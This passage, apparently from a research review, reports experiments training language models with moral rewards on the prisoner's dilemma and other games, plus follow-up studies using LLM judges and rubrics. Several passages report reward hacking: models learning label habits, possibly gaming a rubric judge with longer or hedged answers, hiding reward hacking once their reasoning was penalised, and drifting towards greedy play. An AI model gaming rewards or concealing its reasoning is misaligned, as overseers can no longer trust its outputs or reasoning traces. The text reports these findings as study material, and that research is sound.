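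The researchers then tested the models on four other games, with an opponent that moved at random and the actions relabeled "action3" and "action4". The table gives the two players' combined payoff, which the utilitarian reward measures. The last two columns are averages against the random opponent.

| Game | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
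| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 3 | 2 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective coordination | 2 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 4 |

Always cooperating gives at least as high a combined payoff as always defecting in every game except defective coordination. Defective coordination is therefore the only game that can show whether the utilitarian model learned to maximise the combined payoff or merely to cooperate. The model cooperated there too, so it had learned a habit that matched its reward in training, much as the CoinRun agent had learned to run right.

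The deontological model did better by its own standard, and in every game it almost never defected against a player who had just cooperated. At test time it mostly defected against players who had just defected, so it wasn't always cooperating, but copying the other player's last move would produce the same pattern. The norm also means something different in defective coordination, where "defecting" is the move that can earn both players 4 points. A model that obeys the norm there avoids the helpful move while its violation count stays low.

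In another check, Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2". All the models kept choosing the word they had learned, so the selfish model appeared very moral and the moral models looked worse. The new labels don't rule out this habit, because the cooperative action, "action3", again had the lower number. Reversing either the rows or the columns of the payoff table alone made little difference, but reversing both made the selfish model look more cooperative than the moral ones.

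The model still behaved as trained when the researchers described the payoffs in sentences instead of a table. When they removed the payoffs and asked, for example, whether to clean the house with a flatmate or wait for the flatmate to do it alone, its choices were closer to random but still tended to match its training. The researchers also instructed the untrained model to follow each theory, but it couldn't produce valid answers, so they couldn't tell whether training works better than a prompt.

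### Follow-ups with other models and other tests

*MoralReason* objects that the training and test games were too similar to prove generalisation. Its authors, An and Du, instead used 680 written dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed, each with two possible actions. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through every dilemma under each of three moral theories and picked an action each time. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to follow one theory and tested it on unseen dilemmas. The model's alignment score rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology.

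These scores compare a model's agreement with the three theories, so they aren't percentages of correct answers. They can also exaggerate the differences if a setting called the temperature is low. If a model's raw agreement is 0.7 with one theory and 0.6 with the other two, the first theory gets a score of 0.58 at a temperature of 0.1 but only 0.36 at a temperature of 1. The correct answers come from Claude, another language model, so the test measures whether Qwen3-4B learned Claude's reading of each theory. It is still a harder test than a new payoff table, because the model can't rely on a fixed pair of moves.

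In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Arth Singh (2026) trained three larger models on the prisoner's dilemma with the game payoff plus half the moral reward. He then tested them on 30 short stories about topics such as corruption and whistleblowing, each with four choices. Each choice has a score from 0 to 1, where lower is more ethical. The table shows the average score under normal conditions and the average increase when an instruction pushed the model towards unethical conduct.

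| Model | Normal, untrained | Normal, moral reward | Increase, untrained | Increase, moral reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.048 | 0.035 | 0.162 | 0.032 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.050 | 0.072 | 0.180 | 0.046 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.086 | 0.065 | 0.046 | 0.043 |

The moral reward made no consistent difference under normal conditions, but it helped the largest model considerably under pressure, even though the stories are unrelated to the training game. In a separate control experiment, a reward of random numbers gave no such protection. One kind of pressure, asking the model to play certain fictional characters, still worked on the trained models.

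But the largest model's accuracy on 200 yes-or-no questions about right and wrong fell from 78% to 66.5%. Singh reports that the trained model still gave readable answers, so its accuracy fell because the training had changed its verdicts. The scores for the stories come from one research group, which didn't check how much annotators agreed, so comparisons between models are more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

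The same reward can also produce different policies in different models. A model card by moralgym, a weaker source than a paper, describes training with a similar deontological reward on prisoner's dilemmas with varied payoffs and prompt layouts. Gemma-2-2B learned to cooperate exactly when the other player had just cooperated. Mistral-7B learned to cooperate at least 94% of the time whatever the other player had done. Both models nearly always follow the norm, but a selfish partner could exploit only Mistral-7B.

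*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trains GPT-4o to imitate example decisions instead of using a reward. Handwritten formulas from economics generate the examples. Someone still has to choose the weight, between 0 and 1, that sets how much morality counts in the moral agent's formula.

*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model trained on game outcomes may memorise its games' conventions or exploit a fixed opponent's habits, so it tests models on new games and new opponents. It also cites Sarangi and Salam, who used reinforcement learning to train small models to reason about what other people believe. The models improved on tasks like those in training but not on tasks with a different structure.

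### When a model interprets the rule

In the prisoner's dilemma, a program can check whether an agent followed the norm by comparing two moves. Few moral rules are that easy to check, so developers of language models also write principles in ordinary language and let a model apply them, as in constitutional AI. Mujtaba and colleagues also describe reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's judgements replace human ratings.

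The principles can be written as a rubric, a list of criteria with a score for each. Singh tested the handwritten penalty for betrayal and also tried replacing it with a rubric score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the trained model's reasoning and scored it from 0 to 4 on whether it followed deontological ethics, was sound and supported the chosen action, and on whether the model was trying to game the test.

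A rule written as a sentence can cover harms that nobody listed. If the gridworld robot's rule is "don't hurt anyone", a model that judges the robot's conduct may well object to running over the dog, even if the designer never mentioned dogs. But the model may also misread the rule. It decides whether "anyone" includes dogs, and may decide differently when the same conduct is described in other words, so the designer no longer knows exactly what the rule covers.

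Misreadings also change how large the penalty must be. Suppose the judge reports an injury on the harmful route with probability d and wrongly reports one on the detour with probability f. The routes then return 16 − dw and 12 − fw on average, so the detour is better only if

w > 4 / (d − f)

The weight must exceed 5 when d = 0.9 and f = 0.1, and 20 when d = 0.6 and f = 0.4. If the judge reports injuries equally often on both routes, no weight is enough.

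Singh found that the rubric scores varied more in the larger Gemma models, and that the rubric's results came closer to those of the handwritten penalty as the variation grew. For a model with 2 billion parameters, he reports scores so uniform that they provided almost no training signal. He credits these scores to Tennant and colleagues, but the rewards they list don't include a judge of reasoning, so the result for this model needs checking. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the rubric and the handwritten penalty gave almost the same protection, with average increases of 0.031 and 0.032, so having a model read the reasoning brought no measurable advantage over a rule about two moves.

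A rubric also gives the model new ways to earn reward without behaving better, and Singh lists several that his experiments can't rule out. The model may write longer answers, hedge more or name ethical theories because the judge scores such answers higher. It may also move towards the judge's own moral opinions, which nobody had compared with people's. He cites Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that penalising a model for what it wrote in its reasoning taught it to hide its reward hacking rather than stop. After such training, reasoning that shows no sign of reward hacking is no longer evidence that the model behaved well.

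The model being trained can also act as the judge. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a small model, Gemma-4 4B, trained on 156 moral dilemmas from literature and supplied its own reward for its arguments. The paper's title describes the result as "decisive but pliable". A model that rewards itself for consistent argument can become more confident in its verdicts without becoming more accurate.

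A bad reward may also affect behaviour beyond the task. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from several families drifted towards greedy play when trained on game payoffs alone, even if they had started out fairly cooperative. In one game, the models honestly told each other what they held and then proposed to take all the coins for themselves.

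Evidence on whether such greed spreads to other situations is mixed. When Tennant and colleagues gave their selfish models an unrelated prompt with no payoffs, the models still tended to choose the "defect" label after the other player had cooperated. In Singh's stories, training on payoffs alone made the 9-billion-parameter model less ethical under normal conditions, raising its score from 0.050 to 0.083. But it left the largest model almost unchanged, at 0.046 compared with 0.048, and slightly improved the Llama model.
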